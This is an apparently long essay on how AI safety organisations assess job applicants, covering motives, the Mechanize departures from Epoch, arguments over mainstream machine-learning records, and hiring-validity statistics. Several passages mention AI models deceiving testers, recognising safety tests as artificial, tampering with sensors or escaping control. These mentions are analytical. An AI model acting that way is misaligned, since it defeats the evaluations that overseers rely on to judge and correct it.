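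Taking a course is a much easier way to show motivation. BlueDot says that safety organisations view its free, thirty-hour AGI strategy course as a strong signal of motivation, but it benefits if people believe this, and it gives no figures on how employers treat applicants who have taken the course. The managers whom 80,000 Hours surveyed often recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, which is some independent support, though recommending a course to newcomers is different from preferring its graduates when hiring. Completing the course can show that someone is curious and has learned the main arguments, which is useful for a candidate with no background in AI risk, but someone who merely wanted a fashionable job could complete it too.

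A written statement takes even less effort, particularly now that AI can write one. Shah said that his team, like many others, had received a deluge of AI-assisted applications and might be less willing to invite open applications in future. The year before, the team had included a question designed to catch language models, but it also caught about 5 per cent of the human applicants. By late 2025 he wasn't sure he could design another that wouldn't wrongly reject quite a lot of people. The team invited open applications again in July 2026 and still asked for a note on motives. An interviewer can learn more by asking which argument changed the applicant's mind, which arguments they reject and what they have turned down as a result.

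An engineer's recent change of mind about AI risk is common and is no reason for suspicion. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about risks from AI and ask what had changed their opinions. Shah recalled that all but one named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. He was speaking from memory and the survey covered only one company, but it suggests that people who build these systems may begin to worry because they see them improve.

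### People who go back to capabilities work

Some people in the field worry less about an applicant's past than about what the applicant will do after leaving a safety job. Safety employers teach their staff how AI systems fail, how to test them and what other organisations are planning. Anyone who has already worked in capabilities presumably has the contacts and skills to return to that work.

Their best-known recent example involves people who left Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In April 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch in 2022, would lead Mechanize, a new company that aimed to fully automate all work. His co-founders, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, also came from Epoch. The three planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI agents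 could use to learn people's jobs.

Besiroglu estimated the potential market by adding up wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, he said the company would begin with white-collar work because physical jobs would need robots. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' work at Epoch but thought automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people. Others asked whether Besiroglu's part in the startup conflicted with his role at Epoch.

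The move made commercial sense because measuring AI and training it require similar tasks and scoring methods. To find out whether an agent can do an accountant's job, an evaluator builds realistic accounting tasks and a way to score the results. A company can use both to train an agent by reinforcement learning. An evaluator's staff therefore learn skills that capabilities companies want, even if they have never worked for one.

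In *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, Chris Leong, a regular contributor to AI safety forums, concluded that forecasting and evaluation organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. He accepted that such organisations benefit from having staff with diverse opinions, who can correct one another's biases, and from people in the field sharing information freely with them. But he argued that both benefits depend on trust. If staff who are less worried about AI use what they have learned to profit from speeding it up, others will share less, and funders will have less reason to support the organisation, however good its research.

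An Epoch employee replied that Leong's attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee said that people will naturally use their knowledge for whatever they think best, and that the field would be badly served if it listened only to forecasters committed to AI safety. Leong agreed that stricter screening could easily have unwanted effects. He was talking about whom to hire and fund, and he denied that anyone should judge a forecast by its author's opinions.

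Stricter hiring might not have prevented Mechanize. Besiroglu was already associate director when Epoch announced its existence, so he had helped to start the organisation that Leong thought should have been more careful. The three founders had also long and openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk, and some readers found the move unsurprising for that reason. An employer looking for a warning would have found it in those opinions, but might have learned nothing from a list of past jobs.

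Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said that he had helped start the institute to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He added that he spoke only for himself and that his staff held many different opinions. If an organisation exists to find out what will happen, some of its staff will change their minds, so even a perfect judgement of their motives when they joined wouldn't predict where they end up.

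One participant drew a different lesson than Leong did, and thought Epoch had been right to hire the three. But this person thought Epoch should have avoided projects likely to speed up AI, such as tests of how well models operate computers, and shouldn't have given Besiroglu the power to start them. Leong doubted that an employer could hire a very able person and permanently refuse to promote them. Someone answered that companies often keep excellent technical staff out of leadership if they are poor at choosing projects. On this argument, motive matters more for research leads than for contributors, because leads decide what the team works on. A contributor who doubts the importance of AI risk may still do good work on a project that someone else has chosen.

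The Mechanize founders are three people from one institute, far too few to show how often people leave safety organisations for capabilities work, or whether those who came from capabilities jobs leave more often than their colleagues. Farquhar and Shah say many former members of their team still work full-time in safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI or the AI Security Institute. They don't say how many have left the field, or what anyone did before joining.

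A move to capabilities work isn't always a loss for safety. Anca Dragan began as Google DeepMind's head of safety and by late 2025 was helping to lead Gemini's post-training, which is a capabilities job by most definitions. Shah described this as an advantage. If he thought something was wrong with a model, he would tell Dragan, who was still his manager, and if she agreed, she could recommend against launching it. His team had no veto, so its influence depended on people like her.

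### Screening for agreement

An employer that judges applicants' motives risks selecting people who agree with it. One reader of the debate about Mechanize argued that if an institute hires only people who expect human-level AI soon, its forecasts will repeat the opinions it screened for. One of Mechanize's founders thought such AI was 30 to 40 years away. A forecasting institute might badly need someone who argues for that view, while a team that wants its members to take short timelines seriously might reject the same person.

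According to Wiblin, most people in AI safety expect AI to acquire goals disastrously at odds with humanity's unless developers work extremely hard to prevent it. Shah, an accomplished safety researcher, thinks this is plausible but unlikely, though serious enough to justify his career. An interviewer who treated pessimism as a sign of commitment would have turned him down. As written, his own team's criterion avoids this mistake because it allows disagreement about the details.

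A sincere person may still act in ways the employer wouldn't like. In May 2025, on a page called *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (2019), Leong criticised Mechanize for going straight to automating software engineering. Barnett replied that he thought a software singularity, in which AI rapidly improves itself by writing better software, was unlikely. He may have been entirely sincere. The two disagreed about what the work would lead to, and questions about whether Barnett cared about other people wouldn't have revealed their disagreement.

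An employer could ask about conduct instead of beliefs. Some participants in the discussion wanted a professional norm against speeding up AI with knowledge gained at a forecasting or evaluation organisation, and compared it to the duties of doctors and lawyers. Others thought this norm couldn't be enforced, because people can't help using what they know, and even patents and non-compete clauses work only a little. One sceptic distinguished a rule about specific confidential information, which many employers already have, from a general duty never to use one's knowledge against a former employer's interests.

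The same person asked whether the general duty would require people who had left OpenAI over safety concerns to use what they had learned there only in ways OpenAI approved of. Safety organisations hire people from capabilities jobs partly for that knowledge. A duty strict enough to have stopped the founders of Mechanize might also stop an engineer from leaving a lab to help METR test that lab's models.

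### An evaluator's independence

Evaluators have another reason to be careful about hiring from the labs. Shah is enthusiastic about outside evaluators because they can learn the details of how a company works without sharing the biases of the people inside it. Someone who has just left the company already knows the details but may still have the biases. They may own shares in the company, have friends on the team whose model they are testing, or see its practices as normal when an outsider would find them alarming.

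Concerns about conflicts of interest differ from doubts about motive, since someone can care deeply about AI risk and still be too lenient towards former colleagues. They are easier to address. An evaluator can ask applicants what financial stakes they hold in AI companies, require them to sell those stakes, and keep them off evaluations of their last employer for a year or two. It can also have someone with a different background check their conclusions. The main drawback for a small evaluator is that the person it keeps away from a lab's models may be the only one on its staff who knows how that lab trains them.

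## The argument that success in mainstream machine learning can mislead

Some people in AI safety would give little weight to an applicant's five good machine learning papers, even if the applicant were sincere and had no conflict of interest. They think mainstream machine learning rewards people for solving problems whose answers are easy to check, and that the most important safety problems are different. If they are right, an employer can learn little from even a brilliant machine learning career about how someone will do in safety research.

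### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known sceptic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One item concerns the hope that a rich funder could solve alignment by hiring "legible geniuses", people whose achievements make their talent obvious to outsiders. Yudkowsky thinks that paying them $5 million each wouldn't produce great alignment work. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

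1. Some fields show researchers quickly and clearly whether a result is good, so outsiders can easily tell who is talented.
2. The hardest problems in alignment don't give researchers this feedback.
3. People who do great work with quick feedback may not be able to do it without.
4. Great achievements in a field with quick feedback are therefore weak evidence that someone will make progress on alignment, and a funder can't buy that progress by hiring the people who have them.

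Yudkowsky adds that legible geniuses chose a field where others would notice their talent, which may not have been the field where humanity most needed it. He also thinks the ability to do alignment work is so rare that any particular genius probably lacks it. A funder who chose the wrong people couldn't correct the mistake later, because neither the funder nor the geniuses could tell good alignment work from bad.

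Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are truly interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, are more likely to make important contributions than someone picked at random. Many applicants for safety jobs fit that description much better than a professor whom a funder has to tempt with millions. He even imagines a world with better prospects, in which half the people entering string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thinks talent from other fields can be useful, but that a funder can't identify the right people by their prizes and papers. He would have somewhat more hope in a credible promise to pay well for good work once it's done.

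Yudkowsky's test is whether a person could have written his list from scratch, unprompted. Nobody else had done so, and he took that as a sign that nobody else could. But one reader privately wrote down a set of disagreements with the list and published them only after someone else posted a similar set. People may keep quiet because they are busy or cautious, or because they think somebody else has already made the point.

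### How much feedback alignment researchers get

Yudkowsky has two main reasons for thinking that feedback is missing. An AI that understands its situation could behave well to deceive the people testing it. And some dangerous options, such as escaping human control for good, may become possible only once the AI is capable enough to succeed, when it's too late to learn from the result.

Daniel Ziegler, who worked on GPT-3 and later joined Redwood Research, described a related difficulty in a podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). Asked about supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge, he said that even a perfect training signal wouldn't be enough, because a system could do everything right in training and then fail afterwards. A researcher who looked only at the training score couldn't tell this system from a safe one. Ziegler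 could explain this difficulty clearly after working on one of the best-known models in mainstream machine learning, although Yudkowsky had written that accomplished outsiders probably don't know where the real difficulties are.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He also thinks researchers will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most general questions. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses having only one chance to align the first truly dangerous system with being unable to learn anything before then. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. They already have toy models of alignment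 failures, and he thinks they can study in advance how an AI might hide its intentions.

His reply suggests a more limited version of the argument. Researchers can train a small model to deceive people and find out within days whether a new method catches it. But they can't learn from the experiment whether a far more capable model would deceive people in a similar way. A strong machine learning record is good evidence that someone can run the experiment properly, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether the small model is a fair substitute for the more capable one.

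Leopold Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about mainstream skills. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. If he is right, employers should want people who have been good at this kind of work. But most of that progress was in making models more capable, and researchers could usually tell fairly soon whether a model had improved. His prediction therefore depends on researchers getting similar feedback in alignment, which Yudkowsky denies.

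### Why researchers may choose easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to explain how able people end up working on the wrong problems. He compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses a hard one, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and leaves technical research. Bob chooses an easier one and soon gets results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. It is easier to see that Bob produces results than to measure whether his work makes AI safer. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

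Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems without noticing. A third newcomer, Carol, wonders how to train an AI that could tamper with the sensors researchers use to check on it. She sees no way to begin, returns to something easier, and later finds a reason to think the easier work will help. A researcher used to publishing twice a year might find being stuck like Carol especially uncomfortable, though Wentworth has no data on this.

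Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky on much but shares some of this concern. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable. He says researchers in other fields often pick problems because they are tractable or only just out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure it can be solved.

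If Wentworth is right, an employer can't solve the problem by preferring applicants with safety publications. Bob has a record of safety work, and perhaps a good reference from a mentor who likes the same sort of project. Yudkowsky likewise complains that most people in the AI safety field work on things where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Their argument therefore casts doubt on much of the evidence that safety employers prefer, as well as on papers from outside the field.

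Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, because in his experience such people can see ways to start on the hard problems. He says a machine learning PhD no longer indicates comparable general skill. He doesn't consider a degree essential, and has only an undergraduate one himself. One critical reviewer replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and was mostly complaining that others didn't share his taste. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible choice of problems that people can solve.

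Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, tries to choose problems that are both important and tractable. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he first asks what stands in the way of a good situation by the time artificial general intelligence arrives, then picks the parts that researchers can study on today's models. This approach is less vulnerable to Wentworth's objection than starting with a familiar method and looking for a use for it, but it could still miss the most important problem if nobody can study that problem on today's models.

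### Two applicants

Imagine that two applicants, Nadia and Tom, want the same research job at an evaluator. Nadia has written five conference papers as first author, each setting a new record on a well-known benchmark. Tom has no publications but has written a ten-page analysis of a safety test. The test puts a model in situations where it could do harm and counts how often it does. Tom argues that a dangerous model could recognise the situations as artificial, behave well and pass.

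Nadia is clearly the safer choice if the employer needs someone to run experiments. She has built working systems five times, and reviewers have checked her reasoning to some extent. Tom's analysis shows that he can think and write clearly, but not that he can train a model or find out why a program crashed.

Tom's record is better evidence of how he chooses problems. He noticed that a test could give a reassuring result for the wrong reason, and an evaluator needs people who notice this. However, it is now well known that models might recognise tests, so the employer should ask what he added, such as a particular clue that gives the test away or an experiment that would show whether models use it. One good analysis could also be luck. Nadia has shown that she can find ideas that improve a score, which is a kind of research taste too. But somebody else chose the benchmark, and she may never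 have had to ask whether a higher score meant the model was better at anything useful.

Neither record shows much about how honest Nadia or Tom is about negative results. Nadia may have tried forty ideas and published the five that worked. It would be a good sign if she reported the failures in her papers, or showed that most of an improvement came from a minor change rather than from the new method in the title. Tom found fault with somebody else's test, which is easier than admitting that his own idea failed. It counts in his favour if he says what evidence would prove him wrong.

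The employer could ask each of them to do the kind of work missing from their record. Nadia could spend a few hours looking for ways a proposed safety test might mislead, and Tom could run a small experiment to check his own claim. Nanda's application task for prospective mentees combines the two. Applicants choose a hypothesis about how a model works, gather evidence for and against it, and write up what they find. He values taste in problems as well as clear writing, and his ideal application teaches him something new.

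### What people have seen at first hand

No hiring manager appears to have published a detailed account of recruiting strong machine learning researchers and then watching them choose poor safety problems. Yudkowsky's claim that most legible geniuses wouldn't understand the real difficulties is a prediction, though he has some experience of trying to interest them. When a reader suggested hiring the mathematician Terence Tao, Yudkowsky said he would gladly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But advisers kept telling him that nobody could pay people of that calibre to work on something that didn't interest them, and he said that attempts with university professors had already confirmed this. Another participant in these discussions said that leading academics had often refused offers of more than $500,000 a year. These offers failed because people didn't want the job, so they provide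 no evidence about the judgement of people who apply.

An organiser of AI safety training in France replied to Wentworth with a more direct report. The organiser had once recruited mainly for intellect, approaching International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. But the people who did well in the long run were those who were motivated, had read about AI risk, reasoned well and were willing to share their work online. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about obvious brilliance, though the recruits were mostly students without long research records. The organiser also thought, as an outsider, that the prominent computer scientist Scott Aaronson had mostly applied techniques from his old field while at OpenAI and hadn't really helped AI safety.

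Redwood Research has given the fullest account of how published success can mislead safety researchers, although it concerns papers and methods rather than hiring. The organisation spent about a year on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of the calculations inside it. In late 2022, Buck Shlegeris spent a week's break in a training course asking himself whether the work made sense. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that they had hoped to explain something as simple as why a model writes "is" or "was", and couldn't. Greenblatt said the papers of the time had made researchers' understanding seem deeper than it was, though he allowed that he and Shlegeris might have read them carelessly.

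When researchers at Redwood listed practical problems that interpretability might solve, they very often found an easier solution that didn't need it. In a project on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they started with complicated methods and took too long to discover that simple ones worked better. Nothing outside Redwood had forced them to reconsider, so they had to notice for themselves that they weren't reaching their original goal, and then resist replacing it with an easier one.

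But this story also supports the case for mainstream training. Gleave said even a mediocre PhD supervisor teaches certain habits, and comparing a new method with a simple baseline is one of them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they started insisting on this comparison after their own mistakes. Someone with Nadia's record might have suggested it in the first week, but might equally have been content to publish a paper on the complicated method.

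### Researchers with and without mainstream records

Several people with mainstream skills have done influential safety work. Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, in 2017, and according to Filan (2021) he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Even Aschenbrenner, who doubts Christiano's more recent theoretical work, credits him with useful conceptual contributions. Ziegler worked on several alignment projects and on GPT-3 at OpenAI, then brought that experience to Redwood's attempt to make models extremely reliable.

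These cases show that someone can have a mainstream record and good judgement about safety. They don't show how often the two go together, because they are few and were chosen from obvious successes, and both men had committed to alignment early in their careers. Until recently there weren't many others to study. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics used to dismiss alignment as "very fringe". A researcher who spent those years on ordinary machine learning may simply have followed their colleagues' advice. Studies of scientists who change fields can provide some of the missing evidence, though they cover other subjects.

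If publications are weak evidence about whether someone can choose safety problems, so is a lack of them, and applicants without papers may also be worse at experiments. Critics of Redwood made a similar point about its reliability project, which used adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training the model on them). They noted that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers and called the project's failure unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences without success. Knowing that history could have helped Redwood choose a better problem.

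Another researcher replied that any ambitious project looks foolish after it fails, and that people had advised them against many projects that later succeeded. Redwood had also said earlier that a lot of the research it most wanted to do wasn't held back much by a lack of top machine learning researchers. It needed people who could improve a classifier and give its data labellers useful feedback, but also reason about how an experiment resembled the problem of aligning a much more capable AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, thought Shlegeris was weaker than most people with machine learning PhDs at experiments but a stronger researcher overall, because he was so good conceptually. An employer who looked only at papers would have missed that conceptual strength.

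### Where the argument is strongest

The case for discounting mainstream success is most convincing when a project can produce good results for years without anyone learning whether it made AI safer. That could easily happen in theoretical work on aligning systems far more capable than today's, or in work on whether a well-behaved model is hiding its aims. It could also happen in designing an evaluation that a company will use to decide whether to release a model, since a flawed test may give clear, repeatable results that are wrong. In these areas, employers should worry most when hiring research leads because, as Gleave conceded, a PhD does little to teach people which results matter for safety.

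The argument is much weaker when a project's success is easy to observe. If a team needs a classifier that catches more dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones, it can measure both kinds of error, and a person who has built accurate classifiers before will probably do it well. Someone still has to check that the test requests resemble those that real attackers will send, but if a colleague does that, a contributor with an excellent machine learning record can do most of the work. Shah's team at Google DeepMind, whose main difficulty Wiblin describes as implementation, probably has many tasks like this.

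## How well publications and experience predict research performance

No AI safety employer appears to have published a comparison of applicants' records with the quality of their later research. The nearest evidence comes from research on hiring for other jobs, a study of biomedical PhD students, and two experiments in which a machine learning conference reviewed some papers twice.

### What a validity coefficient means

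Psychologists who study hiring judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between a measure taken before hiring and performance afterwards. A measure with a validity of 1 would rank people exactly as their later work did, while one with a validity of 0 would be no better than choosing at random.

Suppose applicants' scores on some measure follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an employer hires the top tenth. The people hired score on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean.) If performance is also normally distributed and rises steadily with the score, their expected performance in standard deviations above the mean is 1.75 times the measure's validity. With a validity of 0.1, they would perform on average about 0.18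 standard deviations above the mean, and about 57 in 100 would do better than the average applicant, compared with 50 if the employer hired at random. With a validity of 0.4, those figures would rise to about 0.7 standard deviations and 77 in 100.

These figures look less impressive when we count the strong performers an employer misses. If a measure has a validity of 0.1, the top tenth of people on that measure includes only about 13 per cent of those who would be in the top tenth for performance. With a validity of 0.4, it includes about 27 per cent. So an employer that interviews only the applicants with the best publication lists will probably miss most of the best researchers, unless publications predict performance far better than other measures do.

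### Interviews, work samples and years of experience

The best general estimates come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They reexamined earlier meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, and corrected what they considered a widespread statistical mistake. These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating. The table gives five of the paper's estimates. Its last column shows the result of the calculation above, in standard deviations above the mean.

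| Measure | Average validity | Middle 80% of settings | Expected performance of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Years of experience before hiring | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 0.12 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers against a fixed standard. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation. A work sample is a task taken from the job, like the work tests that METR and Apollo Research set.

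The same selection method can work much better for one employer than for another. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. Some of the variation probably comes from how carefully employers design their procedures. A cautious employer might prefer work samples, which have a lower average but do slightly better at the bottom of the range.

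Measures specific to the job generally predicted performance better than tests of broad traits such as personality or mental ability. This is encouraging for safety employers that rely on work tests, but 53 of the 54 studies behind the estimate for work samples tested people who already had the job. Work samples also suit candidates who already have the relevant skills. A published researcher who could learn to design evaluations in six months might do badly on an evaluation task today, and the employer would learn little about how quickly they would improve.

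Employers can combine several measures. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues estimated that the best weighted combination of six common measures would have a validity of about 0.61, with structured interviews given the largest weight. A publication list that predicted little on its own could therefore still be worth considering if it added something that the interview and the work test missed.

There is no reliable estimate of how well reference checks and work trials, two methods that safety employers especially like, predict performance. An influential 1998 summary gave a validity of 0.26 for reference checks and 0.44 for job tryouts, which resemble work trials. The figure for tryouts came from a 1972 technical report on hiring in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues set both figures aside because they couldn't examine the evidence properly. They also set aside the summary's estimate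 of 0.10 for years of education, which is the closest it has to a figure for a PhD.

All these averages are only loosely relevant to alignment research. They pool many occupations without a separate estimate for researchers, and a supervisor can often see within months whether an employee is doing an ordinary job well. Even then, supervisors don't agree perfectly. To adjust for this, Sackett and colleagues divided the observed correlation by the square root of 0.60, the correlation they generally assumed between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. For work samples, this kind of adjustment raised the average from 0.26 to 0.33.

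Experts on alignment probably agree less than that about whose research is good. If their ratings correlated at only 0.3, a measure with a true validity of 0.4 would appear to have one of about 0.22. A lab might then conclude that nothing it measured at hiring mattered much, when the problem was that it couldn't tell good research from bad.

Most safety employers also have too few researchers to learn much from their own data. With 50 researchers, an observed correlation of 0.25 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.5. An employer would need nearly 800 researchers to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.1.

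### What years in a job can tell an employer

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) gives the lowest figure in the table, which is the most relevant to applicants from capabilities jobs. The project examined more than 80 workplace studies from the previous 60 years, according to Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, but the estimate for job performance rests on 32 studies with about 8,500 people. The 1998 summary gave experience a validity of 0.18, but that figure mostly reflected how long people had spent in their current job, which an employer can't know about an applicant.

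Van Iddekinge and colleagues concluded that the measures of experience employers commonly use are generally poor predictors of both performance and turnover. This is evidence against ranking applicants by years in industry. A count of years doesn't distinguish an applicant who spent three years at an AI company designing training runs from one who spent them maintaining a billing page.

Experience may still be useful despite this result, because the people in such studies had mostly been hired already, so few can have lacked the basic skills for their jobs. A minimum of three years' technical work, like the one in Google DeepMind's engineering posting, may help exclude people who can't program, even if someone with nine years is hardly a better prospect than someone with four. The type of experience may also matter more than its length. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience with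 particular tasks predicted performance in training, though only a few studies had looked at this. That fits Hobbhahn's advice to do a project very close to the work one wants to be hired for.

### Which PhD applicants went on to publish

In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) followed all 280 students who entered a group of biomedical PhD programmes at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They counted the first-author papers each student had published from the PhD by July 2016, then examined what in the student's original application might have predicted that number.

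Of the 280 students, 50 had at least three first-author papers, 151 had one or two, 41 had only co-authored papers led by someone else, and 38 had published nothing. Undergraduate grades and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test, were much the same in all four groups. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, likewise found that GRE scores at Vanderbilt University didn't predict who would publish more first-author papers.

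The North Carolina students who published most had arrived with about as much research experience as those who published least. Students averaged about 18 months of experience, but the amount varied widely. Interview scores also failed to predict who would publish most. Applicants typically had five half-hour interviews with faculty, and those who later published most had scored no better than the others.

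Only the referees' ratings predicted how many first-author papers students wrote. Each applicant had three referees, usually former research supervisors, who sent a letter and also chose a grade from "exceptional" down to "below average". The 78 students with the best average grades wrote an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 for the 62 students whose grades averaged "outstanding", the second-highest grade. The gap is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups still overlapped a great deal. The ratings didn't predict who would finish the degree or how quickly.

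The employers MATS interviewed dismissed professors' references because professors praise everyone. Hall and colleagues also found that most letters for successful applicants were positive, but the grades referees gave differed enough to be informative. A referee who writes a warm letter for an above-average student may still hesitate to tick "exceptional". This gives some support to the standard form the employers wanted fellowship mentors to fill in, although nobody in the North Carolina study had to choose between a reference from a professor and one from a specialist in the applicant's new field.

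For a safety employer, the study has two main gaps. Hall and colleagues didn't test whether papers published before the PhD predicted papers published during it, and they measured success by counting papers, regardless of how important the research was or where it appeared. Someone who thinks the field rewards publishable work on the wrong problems could accept every result and still say that the referees had only predicted who would produce more of that work. A student's output also depends on the supervisor, the laboratory's funding and luck.

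The researchers could follow only students who had enrolled. The university received about 1,300 applications a year, interviewed around 300 people and admitted 220 to 250, of whom about 85 enrolled. Nearly all admitted students had done substantial research before, so the study can compare ten months of experience with thirty but can't show how someone with none would have done. The interviews may also have been useful for screening out unsuitable applicants, who don't appear in the results.

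### Why people already hired can mislead an employer

An employer that checks what predicted performance among its own staff has the same problem. Correlations among the people it hired can differ greatly from those among everyone who applied, a distortion called range restriction.

When an employer selects people on a useful measure, the measure looks weak among those it hires. Suppose that scores on a test have a correlation of 0.4 with performance among applicants, and an employer hires the half with the higher scores. Because it hires no low scorers, the spread of scores among its hires is only about 60 per cent of the spread among applicants, and the correlation falls to about 0.25. An employer that hires a smaller share of applicants will see an even weaker correlation.

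Hiring mainly narrows the spread of whatever the employer used to choose people. If it hired on publications and later gave its staff a new work test, the spread of test scores would usually be close to normal. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier research had taken the large correction suited to measures used in hiring and applied it to studies that gave existing staff a new test, which made many selection methods look better than they were. Critics replied that a narrowed spread can still matter when researchers test existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but only if the new measure closely resembles the old one and the employer had hired a very small share of applicants. Many safety employers and fellowships do hire a very small share. An employer that has always screened hard on papers would therefore struggle to learn from its own researchers whether papers matter.

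Range restriction can also make two unrelated qualities look opposed. Suppose that half of 100 applicants for safety research jobs have a strong publication record, and that half of the 100 also have good judgement about which safety problems matter. The qualities are unrelated, so 25 applicants have both, 25 have only the record, 25 have only the judgement and 25 have neither. An employer hires everyone with at least one of the two.

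| | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record | 25 hired | 25 hired |
| Weak record | 25 hired | 25 rejected |

The employer now has 75 researchers. Of the 50 with strong records, half have good judgement. The other 25 all have good judgement, because the employer hired people without strong records only if they had it. The correlation between record and judgement is −0.5 among the staff, although it was zero among the applicants. A manager who knew the staff well could accurately report that the published researchers tended to have worse judgement. But the manager would be wrong to hold papers against the next applicant, who has a 50 per cent chance of having good judgement with or without a strong record.

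The distortion can also hide a real advantage. Suppose that 35 applicants have both a strong publication record and good judgement, 15 have only the record, 15 have only the judgement and 35 have neither. Of the applicants with strong records, 70 per cent have good judgement, compared with 30 per cent of the others, so a sensible employer would count the record in an applicant's favour. If the employer again hires everyone with at least one quality, 70 per cent of its published researchers will have good judgement, compared with 100 per cent of the rest. The manager would reach the same conclusion as before, but acting on it would now make hiring worse.

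The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar argument about universities in *Graduate Admission Variables and Future Success* (1975). Admissions committees let high grades compensate for low test scores, and vice versa. Admitted students with low scores therefore tend to have other strengths, so each measure on its own predicts success poorly among them. Dawes concluded that a weak correlation among admitted students is no reason to stop using a measure. The same caution applies to the GRE results from North Carolina, since students admitted with poor scores had presumably impressed the committee in some other way.

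Managers who distrust papers may still be right, but these examples show that impressions of colleagues can't settle the question. In the first example, half the published researchers did have poor judgement, and an employer that ignored this would hire many people who chose bad problems. The same problem affects the finding by the organiser in France that motivated recruits did better than brilliant ones, since anyone who joined without obvious brilliance was probably unusually motivated.

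To avoid the distortion, an employer would need to know how the people it rejected performed later. That is easier in research than in most jobs because much of the work is public. An employer could take everyone who applied in 2022, find what they had published since, and ask experts to judge it without knowing who had been hired. This comparison would still miss people whose companies kept their work secret, and the applicants the employer hired might have done better partly because they got better colleagues and more computing power.

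### Two committees, one paper

Even if good papers are a sign of a good researcher, acceptance by a top conference is a rough measure of their quality. NeurIPS has tested how rough this measure is by sending some submissions to two committees that did not see each other's decisions.

In 2014, both committees completed their reviews of 166 papers. They disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. The sample was small, and the true share of accepted papers on which they would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 64 per cent.

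The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement about 35 per cent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent.

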